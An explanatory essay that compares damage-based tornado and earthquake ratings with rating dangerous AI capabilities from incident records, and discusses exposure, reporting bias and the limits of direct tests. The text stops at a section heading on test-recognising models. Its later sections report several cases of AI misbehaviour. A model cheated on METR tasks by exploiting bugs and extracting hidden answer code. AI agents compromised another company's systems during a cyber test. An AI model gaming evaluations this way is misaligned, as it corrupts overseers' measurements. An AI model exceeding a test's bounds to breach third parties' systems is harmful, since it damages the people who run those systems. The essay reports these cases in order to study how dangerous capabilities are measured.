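# Rating dangerous AI capabilities by the harm they cause

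## What does it mean to rate a hazard by the harm it causes?

Rating a hazard by the harm it causes means inferring how strong it was from what it did. A hazard here is any source of possible harm, considered apart from any protections against it. Examples include a tornado and an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability to help somebody break into a hospital's computers. Meteorologists rate most tornadoes by their damage because there are seldom instruments where a tornado passes. Databases of harm linked to AI systems now provide data for trying a similar approach with AI capabilities.

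On 22 May 2011 a tornado crossed Joplin, Missouri, killing 161 people and injuring more than 1,000. No instrument measured the wind that destroyed the buildings. The nearest weather radars were more than 60 miles away and could only detect conditions above 5,000 feet. The area's only wind gauge, at the airport, was five or six miles north of the track and recorded gusts of about 54 mph. Kuligowski, Lombardo and colleagues (2014) therefore estimated the wind speed from wrecked buildings and the directions in which trees had fallen. In *Technical Investigation of the May 22, 2011, Tornado in Joplin, Missouri*, a report for the US standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), they put the maximum at 175 mph, with an upper bound of 210. They also warned that damage shows only the minimum wind speed. If a power line normally fails at 110 mph and surveyors find it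 down, the wind may have been that strong or much stronger.

Evaluators who cannot test a dangerous AI capability, or cannot trust the test, can likewise turn to incidents, which are recorded events that link an AI system's behaviour or use to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers compile largely from news stories, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Its editors accept proven, alleged and near harm, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes. Whether anyone can estimate an AI system's strength from such a collection, as NIST estimated wind strength from debris, depends on what else affects whether harm occurs and is recorded.

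### Capability, propensity and what stands in the way

A capability is something an AI system can do when somebody uses or directs it, whether or not it ever does. Propensity is how readily the system does a harmful thing it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. Its poor allocations come from this tendency, since its allocations are excellent when gender and age play no part.

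Nobody observes either property directly. Testers infer a capability from answers, and the usual model for doing so comes from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the capability of the system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. In this model, more capability always helps. Propensities need a different curve because too much and too little can both do damage. For example, a system that avoids all risk fails at some tasks, and so does a reckless one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves to get a hill-shaped curve, with the range of suitable propensity in the middle. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

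A tester who uses the formula knows how many tasks the system faced and has an estimate of how hard each one was. An incident record usually contains neither, and this causes most of the problems with damage-based ratings.

The missing information is what disaster researchers call exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a reference page on disaster terms, defines exposure as the situation of people, housing and other assets in hazard-prone places, and vulnerability as the characteristics that make them more susceptible to a hazard's effects. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure and vulnerability were high in Joplin, where some 20,820 people lived in the affected area, 82 per cent of the city's homes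 had no basement, and there was no community shelter. The same wind over empty pasture could have left surveyors almost no damage to rate.

For an AI system, exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or attacks attempted. Vulnerability is how easily the exposed people or systems are harmed. A hospital that patches its servers becomes less vulnerable even if attackers keep using the same model.

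Realised harm is harm that has occurred, as distinct from harm that could have occurred. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this distinction in its framework for classifying AI harm. It also points out that tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, is easier to detect than intangible harm. Harm records are therefore biased towards injuries and lost money. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) insist in *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, that a dangerous capability is a potential for harm. Realised harm also depends on where the model is used, what the user intends and which filters act on the output.

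### From a capability to a recorded incident

A dangerous capability appears in the record of harms only after someone uses it to do damage and others detect the damage, trace it to an AI system and report it. Suppose a criminal wants to use a model to attack a hospital's network. He needs access to the model, through an account or a copy he can run himself, and he has to attempt the attack. The attempt may fail, and even a successful attack may do no damage if the hospital restores its files from a backup that night. If there is damage, somebody has to detect it and connect it with an AI system, which is hard when the model's only trace is competent code. Finally, somebody has to report the case where the people who maintain a database will find it.

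The same chain applies to accidents, but the terms mean slightly different things. An "attempt" is a mile driven or a conversation held, and a "success" is any time the system does the harmful thing.

The chain makes a product:

**recorded incidents = attempts × chance of success × share of successes that do damage × share of those reported**

or, in letters, R = N × s × d × r. Access works through N, since people without access make no attempts, and detection works through r, since nobody reports what nobody has noticed.

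Risk modellers already use close relatives of this formula to forecast harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage from each success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies attack volume, success probability and harm per success, then subtracts the same product for attacks without AI. Neither needs a term for reporting, because a forecast concerns the harm itself. A rating based on records runs the calculation the other way:

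s = R / (N × d × r)

The analyst can look up R, but the other quantities on the right are mostly guesses. Twelve recorded incidents fit a system that succeeds in 80 per cent of 30 attempts, if half the successes do damage and every damaging case reaches the database. They fit equally well a system that succeeds in 1 per cent of 12,000 attempts, if half the successes do damage and a fifth of those cases reach the database. If N, d and r could each lie anywhere within a tenfold range, the estimate of s can span a factor of a thousand. Collecting more incidents of the same kind does not help, because it adds to R without narrowing the ranges for N, d and r.

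Trends in harm have the same weakness. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that, in its own equation, harm may rise because there are more attacks, because attacks succeed more often, because each success does more damage, or through some combination of these, and the size of the rise does not identify which. An analyst has to estimate each term separately. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure does harm. It argues that estimating the failure probability takes either tests with known error rates or logs of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The organisations that run the systems are the most likely to hold such logs, so the paper recommends working with them rather than relying on public databases alone.

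Neither d nor r can exceed one, so there must have been at least R successes. As with the fallen power line, the record sets a minimum but no maximum, so a count of zero rules out nothing. The minimum holds only if the reports are true and each describes a separate event, which is not guaranteed. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a second large collection, tends to pick up composite stories alongside single events, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

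Even with exact values for N, d and r, the chance of success would not measure the model's capability alone, because it also depends on whether the model refuses the request, which targets attackers choose, and how well those targets defend themselves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of help that AI can give an attacker: a higher probability of success, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger, richer and better-defended victims. If criminals use a more capable model to attack harder targets, their success rate may stay the same.

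Measurements suggest that these quantities vary separately. Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological dangers, scoring what each model knew, how well it resisted persistent manipulation, and how usable its output was when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the more resistant models did not produce less usable output when they complied. Correlations between the three scores ran from about 0.33 to 0.56, though these figures are rough because only twelve models were tested. A language model scored resistance and output. It ranked responses in broadly the same order as three human experts did, but its scores were about 24 points higher than theirs for resistance and 18 points higher for output on a 100-point scale, so they can be used to compare models but not to measure absolute risk. Safeguards outside the model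 can also matter a great deal. In the most extreme case, silent blocking by the service around the model reached 78.6 per cent. A rating based only on the harm that got through would reflect this blocking as well as the model.

### Noisy indicators and context-dependent ones

An indicator is an observable effect from which people infer a hidden quantity. Psychologists have long worried about whether their indicators reflect the quantities they infer, since they cannot check a personality score against a direct measurement of personality. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the classic account by Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in which the question arises whenever a tester interprets a test as a measure of something that cannot be measured directly.

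*Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides construct validity into parts, several of which raise doubts about incident counts. Content validity is whether a measure covers all the important aspects of the phenomenon, and an incident count covers only those that harmed someone who reported it. Convergent validity is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant validity is whether it stays the same when only something else has changed. An incident count seems weak here because it can double when the number of users doubles. Predictive validity is the measure's relation to later performance, which can be checked wherever a good measurement later becomes available.

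Direct tests of AI systems have trouble with the same questions. *The Benchmark Trap* calls many benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) largely useless because their makers offer so little evidence of what they measure. An imperfect count of incidents is therefore still worth having if it adds something to the existing tests. Whether it does depends on the kind of error it contains.

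Some error is random noise. Kuligowski and colleagues estimated the wind at Joplin High School at about 140 mph, give or take 15, while other teams' estimates for the same building ranged from 120 to 158 mph. If such errors are independent and aren't biased in the same direction, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates, so the average of a hundred is ten times as precise as a single estimate.

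Other errors come from the surroundings, and every reading taken in those surroundings shares them. A team from the American Society of Civil Engineers spent five days surveying Joplin and found no building damage that pointed to winds of 200 mph, the threshold of the top grade on the Enhanced Fujita scale, although it put the maximum wind at around that speed. The team concluded that it could not have found such evidence, the News Tribune's *Study says Joplin homes poorly built for wind* reported, because no building there was strong enough to register it. A thousand more houses of the same construction would have made no difference. This is a context-dependent indicator: its value changes with the surroundings even when the hidden quantity stays the same. One way to write the difference is

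reading = true value + error from the surroundings + random error

where averaging wears down the last term and leaves the middle one whole.

A constant error would matter less than one that varies from case to case or with the quantity being estimated. Bathroom scales that read two kilograms heavy still put a family in the right order of weight. In tornado ratings, the error seems to vary with the tornado's strength. The NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's project *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?* found that radar often gives higher wind speeds than damage does, and that the gap widens as tornadoes get stronger.

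Incident counts look much more like the Joplin houses than like the disagreeing surveyors, because their biases affect the whole sample and don't average out as it grows. The databases rely on media coverage and so overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges about its own data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, says that public attention to AI increases reporting, while familiarity reduces it once AI failures stop being news. It suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger effect. Agreement between counts is weak evidence that they are accurate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a test can return the same score repeatedly while systematically missing part of what it is meant to measure, and two databases that draw on the same newspapers can likewise agree because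 they miss the same incidents.

### An event, a risk and a capability

A rating can measure the harm done by one event, the risk of a system in use, or the capability of the system. These can differ widely, as the 2011 Joplin tornado shows. It was the deadliest single tornado since official US records began in 1950, but the risk to the city had looked low because only one tornado of grade 2 or above had struck Joplin itself in the preceding decades, in 1971. The hazard was the wind, and deaths were only loosely related to its strength, since about 40 per cent of them occurred where the estimated wind was no stronger than grade 3.

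A severity rating grades an AI incident by how much harm it did. It describes only that event, and assessing the risk of a system in use also requires a likelihood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scheme that combines six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with bands of likelihood, so the same severity can correspond to very different levels of risk. Where records of use exist, an analyst can instead compute a harm rate, which is harm divided by exposure. That rate still applies only to the system in its setting, with its present users, safeguards and victims.

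A model's capability stays the same when its setting changes, but the harm it causes may not. If a company withdraws a model from sale, the risk from its use falls, though the model can still do everything it could before. If hospitals improve their defences, attacks do less harm, though the model is no less skilled. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Incidents are cases of performance that caused harm and that somebody noticed.

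To infer from a severe incident that a system is risky, we need to know its exposure and how often such incidents occur. Judging its capability from that risk also requires knowing its propensity, its safeguards and how vulnerable the people it harms are. The central difficulty in rating AI by the damage it does is that it is easy to skip both steps and treat a terrible event as proof of a powerful system, or a record without serious incidents as proof of a weak one. Such a record may be the more misleading of the two, because a very capable model that only a few dozen people can use is likely to have one.

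## How are tornadoes and earthquakes rated by their damage, and how accurate are the ratings?

Researchers have compared nearly two hundred tornado ratings with radar measurements of the same tornadoes' winds. The ratings were often too low, and in one sample they averaged more than one grade too low on a six-grade scale. Earthquake estimates based on damage can instead be too high. Some seismologists used damage reports from 1811 and 1812 to estimate the magnitudes of three American earthquakes, and others now think those estimates were much too high.

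### From Fujita's scale to the Enhanced Fujita scale

Theodore Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, introduced his scale in 1971. It had six grades, F0 to F5. As Lyza, Brooks and Krocak (2025), in *Where Have the EF5s Gone?*, recount, he began with the wind speeds. He divided the range between the top of the Beaufort scale, which sailors use for ordinary winds, and the speed of sound into twelve steps:

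v = 6.302 × (F + 2)^1.5

Here v is the wind speed in metres per second and F is the grade, so F5 starts at about 117 metres per second, or 261 mph. Fujita then matched a description of damage to each grade he used. At F5, whole frame houses are thrown off their foundations.

Engineers who examined the worst-hit places repeatedly found that weaker winds could have done the same damage. The 1997 tornado at Jarrell, Texas, is officially rated F5, but two engineers argued that F3 winds could have caused the damage because the tornado stayed over each spot for a long time and the houses were poorly attached to their foundations. The National Weather Service (NWS) raised its rating of a 2002 tornado at La Plata, Maryland, from F4 to F5, then lowered it again when a structural engineer found serious flaws in the houses that had justified the increase.

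The NWS replaced Fujita's scale with the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale in February 2007. The new scale came from a project described in Texas Tech University's *A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF-Scale)* (2004). Its designers wanted lower wind speeds, but they also wanted an old F3 to remain comparable with a new EF3, so that the historical record would still be usable. They asked six NWS employees to grade the new scale's damage descriptions by Fujita's criteria, and fitted a line through the results:

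EF wind speed = 0.6246 × F wind speed + 36.4

Both speeds are three-second gusts in miles per hour. After rounding, the grades compare as follows.

| Grade | Fujita scale, mph | Enhanced Fujita scale, mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45–78 | 65–85 |
| 1 | 79–117 | 86–110 |
| 2 | 118–161 | 111–135 |
| 3 | 162–209 | 136–165 |
| 4 | 210–261 | 166–200 |
| 5 | 262–317 | over 200 |

### Rating a house and then a tornado

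Suppose a tornado tears most of the roof off an ordinary two-storey house but leaves the walls standing. The surveyor first chooses a damage indicator from a list of 28, which covers 26 kinds of building and structure plus hardwood and softwood trees. The indicator for this house is "one- or two-family residence".

The surveyor then grades the degree of damage. The scale for houses has ten degrees, and the sixth is the loss of large sections of roof with most walls still standing. For that degree, the published table lists an expected wind speed of 122 mph, with a lower bound of 104 and an upper bound of 142. If the house is of normal construction, the surveyor uses the expected speed, which falls in the EF2 range.

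Surveyors then adjust the estimate for construction quality. They estimate a speed below 122 mph if the wood is rotten where the roof meets the wall, or if there are two nails where there should be three, and a higher speed if metal hurricane clips held the roof. Because 104 mph is EF1 and 142 mph is EF3, the same missing roof can be rated EF1, EF2 or EF3, depending on what held it down. Canada has its own version of the scale, and the Government of Canada's *Enhanced Fujita scale damage indicators and degrees of damage, chapter 2* includes more specific rules. For example, surveyors move towards the upper bound for some kinds of roof damage if the house has a hip roof, which slopes on all four sides.

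Suppose the same tornado also knocked down most of the walls of several houses a mile from the first. The Storm Prediction Center's *The Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF Scale)* works through this example and gives an expected wind speed of 152 mph, within a range of 127 to 178 mph, which makes the damage EF3. The whole tornado is also rated EF3, because its rating represents its strongest wind at any time. The scale's planners insisted that no single building should decide a tornado's rating, so surveyors are supposed to look for several indicators of the highest winds, examine them on the ground and weigh them together.

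The wind speeds in the tables are estimates. The Texas Tech team considered calculating or simulating when each structure would fail, but did not have the money. It instead asked six experts (engineers, meteorologists and an architect) for their best estimates over three rounds, following a procedure that earthquake specialists had developed for quantities they could not measure directly. The expected speed for each degree of damage is the average of the six experts' answers. This method makes ratings more consistent, but if all six experts guessed too low for a type of building, every rating based on that type will be too low.

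### Why a weak building limits the rating

A flattened barn or a fallen power line shows only that the wind reached at least a certain speed. There is therefore a limit to the wind speed each indicator can show, as seen in these figures from the revised tables.

| Indicator | Worst damage listed | Expected wind, mph | Upper bound, mph | Highest grade at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small barn | Total destruction | 112 | 131 | EF2 |
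| Single-wide mobile home | Destroyed, debris blown away | 127 | 148 | EF3 |
| Softwood tree | Stripped of bark and most branches | 131 | 153 | EF3 |
| Hardwood tree | Stripped of bark and most branches | 143 | 167 | EF4 |
| One- or two-family house | Well built, swept off its slab | 200 | 220 | EF5 |

Damage to a house can be rated near the top of the scale only if the house was strong. The 2004 proposal put total destruction of a house at 170 mph, with an upper bound of 198, so no house could have supported an EF5 rating. Its designers acknowledged that the actual wind might have been stronger. A later revision added the last row of the table, which applies only to a well-constructed house. If the house was not bolted to its foundation, a much weaker wind could have carried it off, so the surveyor has to assume a lower speed.

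According to Lyza and colleagues, only 12 of the 28 damage indicators have wind-speed ranges that reach EF5. Only four have an expected speed that high: large shopping malls, buildings of five to twenty storeys, taller buildings, and institutional buildings such as hospitals. A tornado crossing farmland is unlikely to hit any of these.

If a tornado hits none of the scale's damage indicators, surveyors can now rate it EFU, for "unknown". They use the same label when they can't reach the damage or can't tell it apart from another tornado's. About 3 per cent of tornadoes rated on the scale are EFU. In earlier decades, the NWS gave some unsurveyed tornadoes EF0 by default. The lowest grade therefore included both tornadoes that surveyors had found to be weak and others they knew almost nothing about. Anyone counting them afterwards would overestimate how common weak tornadoes were.

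### What radar found

*Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate* (Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues, 2021) compared official ratings with measurements from Doppler on Wheels, a set of truck-mounted radars that crews drive close to storms. A Doppler radar measures how fast rain and debris are moving towards or away from it. It misses motion across the beam, so the team added the part of the tornado's forward movement that the radar had missed. The team also corrected slightly for the width of the beam, which blurs the sharpest peaks in wind speed.

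The crews collected data on 140 candidate tornadoes between 1995 and 2006, and the team analysed 120 of them. It could confidently match 82 of these to an official record with a rating, and 45 of those were rated EF1 or higher. The main results come from different groups of these tornadoes, so their sample sizes differ.

The median peak wind among the 120 tornadoes was about 60 metres per second (134 mph), near the top of EF2. Between 20 and 25 per cent had winds capable of EF4 or EF5 damage, depending on which measurements the team included. The NWS gave those ratings to only 7 per cent of the 82 tornadoes that had both radar measurements and NWS ratings. It gave them to 1 per cent of all tornadoes recorded in the same region and season, but comparing that figure with the radar data overstates the error, because radar crews deliberately drive towards the most promising storms.

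On average, the ratings of those 82 tornadoes were 1.5 grades too low, or about 20 metres per second (45 mph). For the 45 rated EF1 or higher, the gap was 1.2 grades. This figure is probably a better test of damage surveys, since it leaves out tornadoes that were rated EF0 only because nobody surveyed them. The Nebraska tornado of 22 May 2004 may have been one of these. Radar measured winds of up to 82 metres per second, equivalent to EF4, but the tornado crossed open country and its official rating is EF0.

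Adding a grade and a half to every rating would not make each one accurate, because the errors vary so much. In the main comparison, 77 per cent of the ratings were at least one grade too low and 23 per cent at least three grades too low, while about 6 per cent were too high. An average correction could improve an estimate of how many violent tornadoes there are, but it would help little in rating any particular tornado.

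All the tornadoes in the sample also came from supercells, which are thunderstorms with a persistent rotating updraught, and nearly all struck the Great Plains, where the land is flat and buildings are sparse. Wurman and colleagues expect ratings to be more accurate in more densely populated regions such as the Southeast. But the pattern does not seem to be limited to the Plains, because the NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory comparison mentioned earlier covered 105 tornadoes from 2011 to 2023 in many kinds of terrain, including places that mobile radars seldom reach. Its researchers cautioned that the relationship between wind speeds measured by radar and those estimated by the EF scale remains very uncertain.

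One reason is that most tornado damage happens within about 30 feet of the ground, while radars usually measure the wind higher up. Wurman and colleagues accepted measurements from as high as 500 metres above the radar, and had data from below 60 metres for only 28 of their 120 tornadoes. The median wind in those 28 was stronger, at 64 metres per second compared with 57 for all 120, so measuring too high seems more likely to have understated the wind speeds than to have overstated them. *The strongest winds in tornadoes are very near the ground* (Kosiba and Wurman, 2023) bases the conclusion in its title on radar measurements from several heights.

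A more serious difficulty is that the radars, as Kosiba and Wurman note, capture the wind over far less than a second, whereas the EF scale uses three-second gusts. A momentary peak can't be lower than the average of the three seconds around it, so this difference makes the radar figures look higher. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows exactly how long a gust has to last to break a house. Other errors would have narrowed the gap between the radar figures and the damage ratings. The radars sometimes missed a tornado's strongest moment, and the NWS occasionally used Doppler on Wheels data when it assigned ratings. It seems safe to conclude that damage ratings on the Plains were too low, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 1.5 grades.

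### Twelve years without an EF5

After a tornado hit Moore, Oklahoma, on 20 May 2013, the NWS did not give another tornado an EF5 rating for more than a decade. Lyza and colleagues investigated whether violent tornadoes had become rarer. At least one tornado received the top rating in 59 of the 134 years from 1880 to 2013, so 56 per cent of years had none. If the years are independent, the chance of ten in a row without one is 0.56^10, or 0.3 per cent.

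This overstates how unusual the gap was, because the researchers chose that decade after noticing it was empty. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one ten-year gap somewhere in a 144-year record is roughly one in six. The case for a change in rating practice depends more on how surveyors rated destroyed houses.

On Fujita's scale, a well-built house swept off its foundation was F5 damage. On the EF scale, the expected wind speed for this damage is 200 mph, which falls in EF4 because EF5 starts just above 200. The boundary is partly a result of rounding, since the designers originally calculated the bottom of EF5 as 200. Under a strict reading of the scale, surveyors can now rate this damage EF5 only if the house was built to a higher standard than the building code requires.

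Surveyors did not apply the rule so strictly at first. They rated the 2011 tornado at Hackleburg, Alabama, EF5 even though the records explicitly describe only one of the dozens of houses it swept away as anchored. They also cited vehicles thrown 150 to 200 yards. The building damage at Joplin did not support an EF5 rating, but that tornado kept it because it had moved parking stops fixed to the ground with steel bars. This change in strictness explains how top ratings could continue for six years after the new scale came in and then stop.

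Lyza and colleagues tested how much the boundary between EF4 and EF5 mattered by counting EF4 tornadoes with official wind estimates between 190 and 200 mph as EF5s. This returned the share of years with a top-rated tornado almost exactly to its level before 2014. The 190 mph cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the gap in EF5s clearly wasn't due to a shortage of tornadoes near the boundary. In the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?*, Lyza said natural causes were highly unlikely to explain the gap.

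The gap ended with a tornado that killed three people near Enderlin, North Dakota, on 20 June 2025. The NWS first rated it EF3, with peak winds of 160 mph (RMU Sentry Media, *First EF5 tornado in 12 years happens in North Dakota*, 2025). The tornado had swept away a farmstead, but the farmstead was poorly anchored, which limited how high a rating the damage could support (First Warn Weather Team, *NWS upgrades Enderlin, ND Tornado to EF-5, ending EF-5 drought*, 2025).

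The Enderlin tornado had also hit a train. Over the following months, NWS staff and wind-damage specialists calculated that it would take winds of more than 210 mph to tip fully loaded grain cars and throw an empty tanker car about 145 metres. The National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) announced the new rating on 6 October. Rail cars are not among the 28 standard damage indicators. If the train had not been there, the tornado would probably still be an EF3 in the official record, even though its winds would have been the same.

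A graph of EF5 tornadoes by year therefore reflects changes in the weather, in how surveyors judge foundations, and in which objects they are willing to consider. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that the most violent tornadoes stopped in 2014 and resumed in 2025.

### Allowing for different building standards

Houses differ between countries, so a table based on American construction can mislead surveyors elsewhere. The European Severe Storms Laboratory published the International Fujita (IF) scale in 2023 to address this. Surveyors first place a building in one of seven classes of sturdiness and then grade the damage, rather than starting with one typical house and adjusting for its quality. The collapse of a flimsy building therefore indicates a lower wind speed than the collapse of a reinforced one. The scale has nine grades, including half-grades at the lower end, and gives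 each central wind speed a 20 per cent margin of error.

The IF scale also accepts direct measurements, including instrument readings taken no higher than 10 metres above the ground and radar readings from below 60 metres. But the NWS forbids its staff to use mobile radar data in a final rating, according to Lyza and colleagues. This keeps ratings comparable between places with and without a radar truck, but it also means that a tornado can keep a rating that researchers have good reason to think is wrong.

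### Earthquakes and the ground beneath the witnesses

An earthquake has one magnitude but many intensities. Magnitude measures its size at the source. Seismologists usually calculate it from the seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the average distance it moved:

M = ⅔ × (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

where M is the magnitude and M₀ is the moment in newton-metres. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Intensity describes how strongly the ground shook at a particular place, judged by the effects on people, objects and buildings. The Modified Mercalli scale runs from I, which hardly anyone feels, to XII, total destruction. Intensity depends on distance and local ground as well as on the earthquake, and in this respect it is more like a severity rating for an AI incident than a measure of capability.

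Researchers estimate the magnitude of earthquakes that happened before seismometers existed from their intensity. They read letters, diaries and newspapers, assign an intensity to each place, and draw contours around the areas that shook equally hard. The larger the area inside a contour, the higher the estimated magnitude.

The best-known American example is the series of earthquakes near New Madrid, Missouri, in the winter of 1811–12. *Seismic Moment Assessment of Earthquakes in Stable Continental Regions* (Johnston, 1996) estimated magnitudes of 8.1, 7.8 and 8.0 for the three largest. *On the Modified Mercalli Intensities and Magnitudes of the 1811–1812 New Madrid Earthquakes* (Hough, Armbruster and colleagues, 2000) reassessed the original accounts and lowered the estimates to 7.2 to 7.3, about 7.0, and 7.4 to 7.5. This revision cut the estimated energy of the first earthquake to roughly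 one-twentieth of the earlier figure.

Part of the reduction came from accounting for soft ground. Rivers were the main transport routes, and many settlers lived beside them on loose, wet sediment. Seismic waves slow down and grow larger when they pass from hard rock into soft ground, so a riverside town can shake much harder than a hill a few miles away. Few people lived on the hills to report weaker shaking. If researchers assume that the land between the riverside towns shook just as hard, they overestimate the area of strong shaking and therefore the magnitude.

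Soft ground was only one reason for the lower figures. Hough and colleagues also thought that earlier researchers had read too much into some of the accounts, assigning intensities of V to VII to many places where witnesses did not describe enough damage to justify them.

The question isn't settled. Bakun and Hopper (2004), in *Magnitudes and Locations of the 1811–1812 New Madrid, Missouri, and the 1886 Charleston, South Carolina, Earthquakes*, used a different method to estimate magnitudes of 7.6, 7.5 and 7.8. These are higher than Hough's estimates but lower than Johnston's.

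Ratings of both hazards are distorted partly by where people live and build. Strong tornadoes on the Plains are often rated too low because they pass through places with little to damage. The witnesses to the New Madrid earthquakes were concentrated along the Mississippi and its tributaries, on ground that shook unusually hard, so estimates of the earthquakes' strength were too high. An analyst therefore can't tell which way to correct a rating just from knowing that it depends on damage.

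### Using events measured both ways

To find the direction and size of an error, researchers need events with both damage evidence and a better measurement. For tornadoes, these include the 82 with both an official rating and radar data from Wurman's team. For earthquakes, they are modern earthquakes that seismometers recorded and people also described. Johnston used these to work out how the area of shaking relates to seismic moment, then applied that relationship to the older accounts.

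This kind of calibration works only if the same damage evidence indicates the same strength in both groups. Hough and colleagues used the same relationship between area and moment as Johnston, so their lower magnitudes came entirely from reassessing the intensities and redrawing the contours. A formula based on modern earthquakes, which had witnesses on many kinds of ground, could not by itself correct for the concentration of witnesses beside rivers in 1811. To correct for that, researchers need to know how soft ground changes shaking, which they can measure by recording the same earthquake on rock and on nearby sediment. Tornado researchers face the same problem if they apply a correction from the open Plains to the suburbs of Alabama, where there are many more buildings for a strong wind to damage.

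Calibration is also weakest for the most extreme events, because there are so few of them. Large earthquakes are rare in the interiors of continents, so estimates for New Madrid rely on a few comparable modern cases. Only one of the 82 tornadoes that Wurman and colleagues matched had an official rating of EF5.

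## Which dangerous AI capabilities cannot be measured directly?

Evaluators cannot directly measure an AI system's ability to design a new pathogen, because a full test would mean making one. They also cannot reliably measure how much the latest models help an untrained person in a laboratory, how long a software project the best models can finish, or what a model does when it has no reason to suspect a test. Partial tests exist for all of these, but their weaknesses matter because direct tests are the obvious way to check ratings based on harm. Such ratings need an independent check, since Wurman and colleagues discovered that tornado ratings were too low only when they compared them with radar measurements.

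### Tests that would be dangerous or illegal

A full test of a biological danger could itself start an outbreak, so evaluators use harmless stand-ins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable widely released model at the time, describes four. OpenAI uses them to decide whether the model has reached the company's Critical level in biology. A model at that level could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help.

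| What the model has to predict | Astra's best reported score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of AAV, a virus used to deliver genes, package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes to SHP2, a human protein, affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammals' receptors | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves alongside bacterial DNA | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

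Astra missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical. But the tests measure the danger only indirectly. The coronavirus experiment, for instance, used viruses that could not reproduce, and it introduced no new mutations. For three of the four tests, OpenAI based its thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, much as the designers of the Enhanced Fujita scale relied on six experts for their wind speeds. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and nobody can check them by seeing whether a model that meets them can design a pathogen.

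Computer attacks are easier to test, because evaluators can let a model break into their own copy of a program. Even these tests are not always safe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which AI agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber test.

### Tasks that are too easy or open to cheating

A test stops distinguishing between strong models once they can do nearly all of its tasks. In the item response formula given earlier, the chance of success approaches one as capability rises above difficulty. Suppose a test has 41 equally hard tasks and a is 1. A model five units above that difficulty would fail 0.3 tasks on average, and a model seven units above it would fail 0.04. Both would probably get full marks, although the second is much more capable.

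ExploitBench has 41 tasks, in which models try to turn known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra got full marks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data inflated the score. On one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound because better prompting or more time might bring out more ability, but this holds only if the answers were not in the model's training data.

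METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) published three estimates of Sol's time horizon, which differ only in how it scored the cheating.

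| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Cheating here meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. This takes skill, but not the skill METR was trying to measure, so scoring it as either a success or a failure isn't quite right. Leaving out the cheating doesn't solve the problem either, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

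METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

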